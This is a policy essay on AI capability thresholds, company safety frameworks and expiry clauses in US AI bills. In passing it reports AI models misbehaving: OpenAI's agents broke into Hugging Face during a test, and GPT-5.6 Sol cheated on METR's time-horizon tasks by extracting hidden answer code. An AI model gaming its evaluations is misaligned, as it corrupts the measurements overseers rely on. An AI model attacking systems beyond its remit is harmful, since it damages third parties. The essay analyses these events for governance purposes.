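Since late 2023, the leading AI companies have tried to tie their own safety rules to what a model can do, whereas the EU's threshold is based on the compute used to train it. The companies' frameworks are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own, but they are the fullest trial so far of capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a duty or limit begins. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that they had reached one of their most serious thresholds.

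### A tripwire, a test and a safeguard

Such rules are known as "if-then commitments". The developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay releasing or even developing the model until they are. Karnofsky (2024) took the term from another paper for his introduction to the subject, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. He had helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president.

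In his main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to coach a novice through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, such as a biological one, with a substantial chance of success, say more than 10 percent. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A developer with such a model may release it only in a form that reliably withholds this help from a determined user. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that terrorists are very unlikely to get them. If it cannot do both, it should not even store the model.

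The ideal test would give novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Since nobody can run that experiment, Karnofsky describes substitutes. Researchers can have novices work with a harmless organism that presents similar difficulties, or have a human expert stand in for the model in a chat to learn which steps advice helps with most. The most common and cheapest test is a set of questions about biology or chemistry.

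Answering such questions is much easier than coaching a novice, so a model that does badly is probably well short of the tripwire. A model that does well might be close to the tripwire or still far from it. Better prompts or tools might bring out an ability that the testers missed, and a model may also pass by repeating memorised answers. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, which means applying the safeguards once tests indicate that the dangerous ability is near.

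He thought the approach could appeal both to people who expect dangerous models soon and to people who think they will never arrive, since the second group would expect to bear little more than the cost of testing. But he did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and he wanted regulation to replace them eventually.

### From High to Critical at OpenAI

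OpenAI's first framework, as Karnofsky describes it, rated models from low to critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower. Under the second version, the company's leaders can approve or reject recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees their decisions, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

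In February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified at the High level for cybersecurity, and called the classification a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, would reach the Critical level. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

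OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI also introduced new monitoring, which requires about 20 percent more computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

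The threshold affected what OpenAI sold and to whom, and the company tightened its controls in August, before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. But under the first framework, from 2023, OpenAI would have had to stop developing a model that still scored Critical after safeguards. OpenAI might have argued in 2026 that safeguards lowered Astra's score to High. Even so, someone who had read the 2023 rules would hardly have expected a launch within two days of the company's first Critical rating.

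In August OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, after the model Astra had neared the threshold and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI can move its thresholds by an internal decision, whereas Congress had to pass a new law each time it moved the date for spaceflight rules.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

According to PC Gamer, Anthropic originally said that its safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

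Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the measures the company will take regardless of what its rivals do from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic's reason is that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

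Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Later in the year, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the policy's rewrite among his reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied with his own list of the company's decisions, including delaying the Mythos model, strictly filtering biology requests and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi accepts that these decisions cost the company a good deal.

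Amodei's list is fair evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. It does not address the complaint about the pledge, which is that outsiders can no longer tell in advance when the company will stop. But outsiders could never be certain of that, because Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if its rivals did not accept similar limits. Karnofsky had recommended "escape clauses" for early commitments, so that a company could stop complying if a less careful developer was close to overtaking it.

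Anthropic's version 3.0 rewrite went further than adding an escape clause because it changed the default. With an escape clause, a company has a duty to pause until it invokes the exception, and it must then explain why it did so. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has evidence of certain facts about its competitors.

### Restraint that depends on rivals

An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic must delay. The duties concern "highly capable" models, defined as those that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

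| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none of them will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such models, or about to have them, have contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
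| Neither of these | No promise to delay |

The first row has a sensible rationale. A company that is a year ahead can spend six months on safeguards and still be first, but in a close race the same delay would lose it the lead. The promise therefore applies when a pause would hurt the company least, but not when competition makes the temptation to cut corners greatest.

Suppose two companies adopt these rules and neither has a lead. The first row then applies to neither. If each can prove that its safeguards are strong, the second row requires each to keep up with the other. If they cannot prove it, or their safeguards are weak, neither has to delay. The same rules could therefore support either a careful or a careless industry, depending on how much the companies can show each other. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often have too little information to know which row applies.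 In later versions, it adds that it may pause in other cases and would "strongly consider" doing so.

OpenAI's framework also has a clause about rivals, but this one loosens a duty instead of creating one. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The clause soon drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025).

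These conditions are stricter than the one in the American nuclear test ban, under which any foreign test ended the whole prohibition. But the third becomes easier to meet once a rival has released a dangerous system, because a second such system adds less risk than the first. The fourth is easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions are met, and it benefits from deciding that they are.

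Outsiders can see most of what OpenAI's clause refers to, because companies announce their releases. Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors' unreleased models and internal security, which are harder for outsiders to observe.

### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic has also found it hard to define the ability that makes a model "highly capable".

| Date | Threshold for automated AI research |
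|---|---|
| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up progress |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, with a clarification that it means progress in AI abilities and not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason |

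The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses an example to illustrate a doubling in the rate of progress. If developers triple their computing power in a year and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two years of gains into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling relative to both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research.

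The first of those comparisons is with a hypothetical world that nobody can observe. One resulting difficulty is whether the threshold is met if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are slowing. In July Anthropic decided that it is not, since the threshold is meant to detect the beginning of runaway acceleration. The company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

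Some earlier changes also gave Anthropic more discretion. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic reason for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought the level it had chosen was dangerous enough. It also replaced fixed tests with an overall case that a model was far enough from the thresholds, and dropped a required sixfold safety margin that it could not measure with confidence. These changes may reflect honest learning about a new subject, but Anthropic made them while building the models the rules would restrict, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it had learned something or found the old rules inconvenient.

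In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. This was a practical answer to the measurement problem, because a report takes little enough work to produce before anyone is certain it is needed. A long pause is much more expensive, and harder to justify inside a company on suspicion alone.

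By the autumn, Anthropic was telling investors in a filing that it might soon meet the revised threshold and might fail to notice a sharp acceleration in time, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. On 10 November it told them that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. According to a document dated 9 November, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's general direction.

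But it matters which statement activates the duties. Under the July policy, Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a highly capable model, and its promises about competitors also concern such models. If the company has met the threshold but no model has, a reader cannot easily tell which of these duties apply. The same ambiguity in a statute would probably lead to litigation.

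Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Anthropic slowed down that autumn. Amodei announced a six-week lag in new models until January, when the company would review its progress and extend the lag if it was not satisfied. He also moved dozens of employees to safety work, with more than 100 to follow. He said the decision was not a response to any incident. If the lag worked as he described, it was a real restraint, but management chose it and can end it.

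### Eleven hours or 270

A legislature might try to avoid such arguments by writing a number into the law. The best-known candidate is METR's 50 percent time horizon. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

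In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the result two other ways. The last column compares each estimate with a hypothetical legal limit of 40 hours.

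| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Over a 40-hour limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

The same model, tested on the same tasks, falls under the limit or far over it depending on how cheating is treated. The interval in the middle row runs from under two working days to more than five working years, because excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

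A statute could specify how to score cheating, but either choice has a drawback. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more scores lower, so a less trustworthy model could avoid a limit that applies to an honest one. If it counts as success, the model gets credit for work it did not do, though finding the hidden code also takes skill of a kind that might worry a regulator.

The 40-hour limit is also higher than METR's tasks can measure. In May METR had said its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. Longer tasks would extend the range, but people need weeks to attempt them, and the models have been improving faster than the tests.

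The legislature could use Karnofsky's buffer and set the limit at 10 hours, which METR can still measure. All three estimates for Sol are over that, although the lowest interval begins at five hours. But Transformer puts the 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. A 10-hour limit would therefore probably have applied to leading models for months, including some that few people thought needed a halt. It could reasonably trigger extra testing or reporting, but a ban at that level would be hard to defend.

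METR still reached a conclusion about Sol, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. This judgement was probably a better guide than any of the three numbers, but a law that relied on such a judgement would have to settle who makes it and on what terms. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers had to approve its post. METR said that it had changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

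## Expiry and review clauses in American AI laws and bills

In the United States, state laws come closest to formal oversight of advanced AI, and Congress has argued since 2025 about whether to block them and for how long.

A budget bill that year would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, without offering federal safety rules in exchange. Negotiators cut the proposed suspension from ten years to five, but in July the Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

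### Three years for both halves

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would preempt, or override, any state law "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model, where development means what a developer does before deployment. States could still regulate how people use AI, and their general laws, including those on privacy and product liability, would continue to apply.

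In return, large developers would have new federal duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines these developers as companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. Every six months, an auditor licensed by CAISI would check whether the plan was good enough and whether they were following it.

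The preemption would end three years after the bill became law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), this would force Congress "to remain engaged" as the technology and the case law changed. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives no end date for the companies' duties. But *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, finds that the sections on transparency and audits would also expire after three years, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported the same. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, says the provisions on CAISI itself would expire too.

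The combination matters more than the length of the period. Suppose the bill had become law on 1 January 2027.

| What expires after three years | The law on 2 January 2030 if Congress does nothing | Who can afford to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Only the preemption | Federal duties continue, and states may regulate development again | People who want stricter rules |
| Only the federal duties | Companies have no federal duties, and states still may not regulate development | Developers |
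| Both | Companies have no federal duties, and states may regulate development again | It depends on the state laws |

Trahan's summary describes the first row, and the lawyers and reporters describe the third. A few protections would outlast both. DLA Piper mentions no expiry date for the section that bars companies from punishing whistleblowers. But that section protects people who report violations of federal AI law, and there would be far fewer federal duties to violate after 2030.

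### What would come back

Preemption stops a state from enforcing a law but does not repeal it. Any state law that had not been repealed would probably take effect again when the preemption ended. The draft borrows heavily from three of these laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature in June. Trahan's office says the bill would "federalize" them, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing state laws and preempting them.

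| | Federal draft | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation | $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audits | Every six months | Not required | Not required | Required |

A large developer might therefore not want the state laws to return. It would have to report incidents to New York and Illinois within three days. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the state penalties may also be harsher, because these laws do not clearly limit the fines for several violations on one day. The developer would again have to comply with a California law requiring public summaries of training data, and with parts of another on marking AI-generated content. It would also have to comply with any new laws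 the states passed.

People who want strict oversight would lose the federal system of licensed auditors, which no state has. Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors, and Virginia has only ordered a study of the idea. CAISI would no longer receive incident reports from the whole country, and it might not continue in the same form if its own provisions expired.

In theory, supporters of stricter rules would have the stronger position in talks about renewal. If the talks failed, they would still have three state laws, and the 2025 vote suggests that developers could not get the Senate to renew the preemption on its own. Developers would have to accept some federal duties to keep state laws preempted.

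That advantage could shrink during the three years. States might repeal laws they could not enforce, or leave them unrevised while the technology changed, and they would have little reason to keep staff for them. A state that had passed no law before the preemption would have nothing to revive. Developers would also follow the renewal more closely than almost anyone else, as the spaceflight companies did when they secured repeated extensions.

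Temporarily extending both the preemption and the federal duties would preserve the bargain. The greater danger for the safety side is that Congress briefly renews the preemption alone, as part of a must-pass bill. The White House would have some reason to favour this, since it has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Congress could guard against it by making the preemption end whenever the federal duties do.

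Safety groups were unwilling to rely on such a bargain. Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

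### Thresholds that can only rise

The draft would have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill, so its authors split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills with most of its contents cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July. His office describes it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

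The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety plan and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A licensed organisation would also assess whether a very large developer's safety measures were adequate.

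Because a company must meet both conditions, a laboratory that had spent billions on research but sold almost nothing would belong to neither group. Its models could still be as dangerous as those of a company with many customers.

Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce would review the rules for safety plans at least once a year and the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending every two years. At each threshold review, the under secretary would decide whether to increase the thresholds and publish the decision with reasons. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule, giving companies time to adjust.

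This is more definite than the EU AI Act, which sets no deadline for the Commission to reconsider its compute threshold. But the under secretary could only raise the American thresholds. The bill directs the official to choose the level that best covers developers who present a catastrophic risk, and to take into account advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold, as in the EU. If the official concluded that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, only Congress could bring them under the law.

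One argument for the restriction is that small developers would know no official could extend the law to them, and the agency could not expand its own jurisdiction. Yet the bill already lets the under secretary issue rules on what safety plans must contain, which may matter more to a company than whether a threshold changes. It seems odd to trust the under secretary to set the content of the duties but not to decide whether smaller models need them too.

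California and New York have chosen other methods. California requires recommendations on whether to update the definitions in SB 53, but any change needs a vote of the legislature. New York's RAISE Act lets officials make rules, so they can settle some details without a vote. The June draft combined the two methods. CAISI would have made recommendations every year, starting by January 2028, and the secretary of commerce would have made rules. If the draft had become law at the start of 2027, CAISI would have made only two or three rounds of recommendations before the provisions expired.

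### "Imminent catastrophic risk"

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. This trigger depends on an official's judgement about danger.

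The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a model, or use of it, will contribute substantially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given help with a weapon that was not publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

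Read literally, that last step adds very little. If a model might foreseeably help someone build a weapon in five years, the risk exists today, so it is "present" even though the harm is distant. A company would argue that Congress must have meant something by "imminent", and a court might well agree. The bill would be clearer if it required the *harm* to be close, or if it dropped the word and stated openly that the power was broad.

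When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is on the bill's list. To suspend OpenAI's work, the secretary would also have had to find a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The definition could support a finding either way. The secretary could have argued that similar agents might attack a hospital or a bank next, and OpenAI could have replied that the actual attack had done nothing on that scale.

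As WLRN describes the power, the secretary may act but does not have to, as was the case for the FAA after the SpaceShipTwo crash. The bill would thus give the secretary wide freedom to stop a company or to ignore even a severe warning. The administration's attitude to AI would be a better guide than the statute to how the power is likely to be used.

The government can already interrupt a company's business by less formal means. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that an export control directive had suspended the use of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national, including those living in the United States. The company found the order too complicated to apply selectively, so it cut off all its customers. The Cato Institute criticised the decision as based on an obscure and debatable evaluation, and saw it as a reason for published rules. A suspension power with a defined condition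 would be better, provided the secretary had to publish the evidence and a court could examine it promptly.

In mid-September the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its prospects were uncertain. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought he could recombine the separate bills for a full House vote in December. Speaker Mike Johnson had just said Congress could not rush AI legislation, and the House was about to leave until after the elections. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins. Either a recombined bill or a new one would reopen the question of which provisions should expire.

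### A ban with no end date

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to permanently ban companies from developing or deploying "superintelligence". Their announcement also promised a temporary pause in advanced AI development.

Their definition covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and systems capable enough to dominate people, for example by overthrowing the American government. Hardly anyone wants to build the second kind on purpose, so a legislature can safely forbid it for good, like the birth of a cloned child in Australian law. The first kind is much harder to define in a permanent statute. Computers have outperformed people at some mental tasks for decades, and the definition, as the bill's summary gives it, does not specify which tasks count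 or which people a system must match.

A permanent ban would therefore still need someone to measure progress and keep the definition usable. Because it would have no expiry date, opponents could not end it by blocking a renewal vote. But companies that want to build more capable systems could instead press for a narrow reading of "human cognitive performance", and a regulator could give them much of what they wanted without a repeal.

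### The case for letting AI laws expire

People who would prefer few AI statutes make the best-developed case for putting expiry dates in AI laws. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) warn that legislators who act early will get the details wrong. Once a law exists, companies adapt to it and consultants earn a living from it, so even a bad law acquires defenders. A large state can also spread its mistakes, because companies often follow its rules everywhere. They cite a California furniture flammability standard that in practice became national and harmed people's health in ways understood only later.

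Their remedy has three parts. A sunset clause requires supporters to prove that a rule has worked before it can continue. A "sunrise" clause delays a rule until the government has the staff and tests to enforce it. A retrospective review measures the results, and the statute should specify in advance who conducts it and which findings would lead to a change. They doubt that American legislators will do all this, since voters reward visible action more than gradual correction. They would rather leave most disputes to the common law, in which courts apply old principles such as negligence to new facts.

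In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier gives the example of a rule requiring truck drivers to place warning triangles near a stopped vehicle. A driverless truck cannot do this, and warning lights would work just as well, but regulators have not approved the change. An expiry date would at least have forced someone to review the rule.

He acknowledges that legislators may promise a serious review to win votes for a bill, then make the law permanent when the review is poor or the politics have changed. A vague clause also leaves companies unsure how much to invest in complying. He suggests setting the review criteria beforehand and using university researchers as independent evaluators. Reviews of federal regulations show how much the outcome depends on the reviewers. Nine agencies examined more than 1,300 rules between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few, while a later study of 22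 agencies found that they changed the text after 90 percent of their reviews.

Under a sunrise clause, an agency that is slow to hire staff, or whose political leaders would rather not regulate, could delay a law indefinitely unless the statute also set a latest starting date. The European Parliament and the Council rejected a very similar mechanism for the AI Act's high-risk rules and chose fixed dates instead.

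### The case against

The Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, objected that the Great American AI Act would build an elaborate system of oversight and then dismantle it after three years, or leave it to "volatile political winds".

Audits would begin within a year of the bill passing and happen every six months after that, so each large developer would be audited four or five times before the duty ended. An auditing firm would need to recruit people who understand advanced models, prove its independence and get a licence, all for about two years of guaranteed business. The best engineers might prefer a job with better prospects. The temporary law could therefore lead to poor audits, which opponents could cite as a reason not to renew it.

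The safety groups' public objections in June concentrated on preemption, but the expiring duties also pose a problem for them. An emergency law can end when the emergency does. But if AI models continue to improve, the models of 2030 will be more capable than those of 2027, and the duty to audit them would lapse just as it became more important. Someone who expects progress to stall or thinks the danger is exaggerated will not find this argument persuasive, but could still accept a review clause in place of the expiry date.

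Dickinson and Frazier would answer that evidence can justify renewing a useful rule. That works well for a rule meant to reduce something common, such as road accidents, because a legislature can compare the numbers before and after, but it works badly for a rule meant to prevent a rare disaster. If no AI system kills 50 people between 2027 and 2030, supporters will say that the audits helped, opponents will say that they were never needed, and the outcome will be consistent with both claims. The companies will, however, have records of what the audits cost. The common law has a similar weakness, since a court usually awards damages only after somebody has suffered harm. Dickinson and Frazier partly concede this, and would accept narrow, temporary statutes for new risks that affect a whole system.

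Audits produce some evidence even when no disaster occurs, for example that a company did not follow its safety plan or that it corrected a fault an auditor found. Under the June draft, the auditors' reports would go to CAISI and to state attorneys general who asked for them, but not to the public. CAISI would brief Congress on the incidents and catastrophic risks that companies reported. Members could then vote on renewal knowing much more than their constituents, as was also the case when Congress repeatedly extended section 215 before the 2013 leak. A public summary of the auditors' findings, due some months before the expiry date, would help voters judge whether the law should be renewed.

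## Temporary and permanent laws compared

A renewal vote is supposed to test whether a temporary law is worth keeping, but legal scholars disagree about whether it usually does. Much of their evidence comes from American tax and insurance law. The nine cases in the table are a useful check on their theories because they cover other fields, namely weapons, surveillance, medicine, spaceflight and AI.

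| Case | Device | If nobody acts | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American surveillance powers | Expiry dates with savings clauses | The power ends, but existing authorisations continue | Congress | Many extensions and four lapses, the latest in June 2026 |
| Export Administration Act of 1979 | Expiry dates | The act lapses | Congress, then the President by emergency order | The rules outlived the act, and a permanent act replaced it in 2018 |
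| Anti-satellite test ban | Trigger (a Soviet test) and yearly expiry | The ban ends within a year or so | The President certifies a test; Congress renews the ban | No Soviet test; the ban expired in 1988 |
| Nuclear test ban of 1992 | Trigger (any foreign test) | The ban continues until a foreign test | Nobody named | India's tests met the condition in 1998, but the United States has not tested |
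| Spaceflight learning period | Expiry date on a limit, with an exception after accidents | The FAA may propose any safety rule | Congress for the date, the FAA for the exception | Eight extensions; no rule after the 2014 crash |
| Cloning and embryo laws in Australia and France | Review clauses | The law stays | Parliament | Australia allowed research cloning in 2006; France revised its laws late |
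| EU AI Act | Adjustable compute threshold, reviews and start dates | The threshold stays and the duties begin on schedule | The Commission for the threshold, subject to veto; the Parliament and Council for the dates | Threshold unchanged; a new law postponed many duties |
| AI companies' frameworks | Capability thresholds | Existing safeguards stay as they are | The company | OpenAI and Anthropic each announced reaching a threshold, and both have rewritten their rules |
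| Great American AI Act (2026 draft) | Expiry date for preemption and most federal duties | Both end after three years | Congress | Still a draft, which its authors split into separate bills |

### Deciding in stages

Gersen starts with the effort a law requires from its supporters. They must get it past every committee and vote that could stop it, and then keep defending it against repeal. A three-year law should take less effort to pass and defend at first, because opponents have less to fear from it and few of them will work to repeal it in the second year when they can block its renewal in the third. When the law expires, however, its supporters need a new act. The total effort may be higher or lower than for a permanent law, but the sunset clause reliably moves some of it to a later legislature.

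That later legislature also knows more. Suppose members think there is a 40 percent chance that a new rule will do more harm than good, and that three years of experience will settle the question. An expiry date gives them a good chance of getting rid of a mistake that would be hard to repeal. If the chance of harm is only 5 percent, an expiry date will probably just force a second vote on a sound rule and give its opponents a chance to defeat it. Gersen therefore recommends temporary laws mainly for new and poorly understood risks.

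Gersen adds that people tend to overestimate a danger after a vivid disaster. An expiry date lets legislators respond without making a lasting commitment while fear is at its height, though it does not calm the public. It should also make lobbyists more honest, because legislators can punish them at the next renewal if they are caught misleading Congress. Gersen compares this to the way investors fund a new company in stages and can stop if the results disappoint.

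Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, disputes most of this. She points out that Congress can correct a lasting law too. In 1993 it wrote into statute a ban on travel to the United States by foreigners with HIV, and in 2008 it removed the ban because scientific opinion had changed. But the correction took fifteen years, which is the kind of delay Gersen hopes to avoid. Kysar is more convincing when she doubts that the public always worries too much. People also dismiss evidence against their beliefs, cling to what they have and give little weight to distant losses. She cites the decades it took to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. Where people worry too little, legislators will struggle to pass a rule even once, and an expiry date means they must pass it again to keep it in force.

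The cases mostly support Kysar's view on learning. Congress seriously reconsidered the PATRIOT Act powers in 2006, but its later renewals of section 215 before the Snowden leak and its recent extensions of the spaceflight expiry date owed little to new evidence. The clearest example of legislators acting on new evidence is Australia's change to its cloning law, which followed a review that the law required. Gersen is right that a scheduled second look can help, but a legislature may be able to schedule one without an expiry date.

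Both scholars acknowledge that a temporary law can also produce misleading evidence. Businesses may rush to use a temporary tax break before it ends, which makes it look more effective than a permanent one would be. If a temporary rule is expensive to follow, they may do as little as possible and wait for it to expire. The legislature could then keep a tax break that does not work and drop a rule that would have worked.

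In *Delegation and Time*, Adler and Walker (2020) defend regular renewal for a different reason, which is that officials often use old laws for purposes that the legislature that passed them never considered and the current one might not approve. They want Congress to reauthorize regulatory statutes regularly, with expiry dates where necessary, though they accept that the drawbacks will sometimes outweigh the benefits. The export control case gives them some unexpected support. Presidents could keep the rules of the lapsed act in force because the emergency powers law of 1977 was broad and had no expiry date. For the lapses to matter, Congress would have had to limit that law too.

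### Insuring against terrorism

Gersen's main example is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorist attacks for three years. Early estimates put the insured losses from the September 2001 attacks at $30 billion to $60 billion, compared with about $19 billion from Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, announced they would stop covering terrorism. Forty-five states let ordinary insurers exclude it as well, but New York and California at first refused. Prices soared, and property insurance for a stadium in Erie County, New York, went from $52,000 to $395,000.

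After the September 11 attacks, nobody could estimate the chance of another, so it was reasonable to try the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act for three years. But one purpose of an expiry date is to give alarm time to fade, and the ordinary slowness of Congress had already done that. The insurance industry had predicted a crisis on 1 January 2002, and the Senate did not hold its final vote until that November. By April, more than a dozen firms were selling terrorism cover for much less than earlier in the year. Gersen answers that Congress is not always slow, since it passed the PATRIOT Act in about six weeks.

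The lobbying is a bigger problem for Gersen, whose theory implies that an industry should be frank if it expects to come back for a renewal. Yet nearly all the insurers' testimony presented terrorism as uniquely uninsurable, unlike hurricanes or earthquakes. The witnesses did not stress that insurers had repeatedly needed government help with natural disasters over the previous 50 years, or that they had sought a similar federal guarantee for those disasters in the three Congresses before 2001. Gersen admits that this is "something of an embarrassment" for part of his theory.

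In 2005 Congress renewed the programme with somewhat higher thresholds for government help and a new expiry date. This was a sensible adjustment to a recovering market, and it is better evidence that Congress was learning than the original hearings were.

### The price of a renewal

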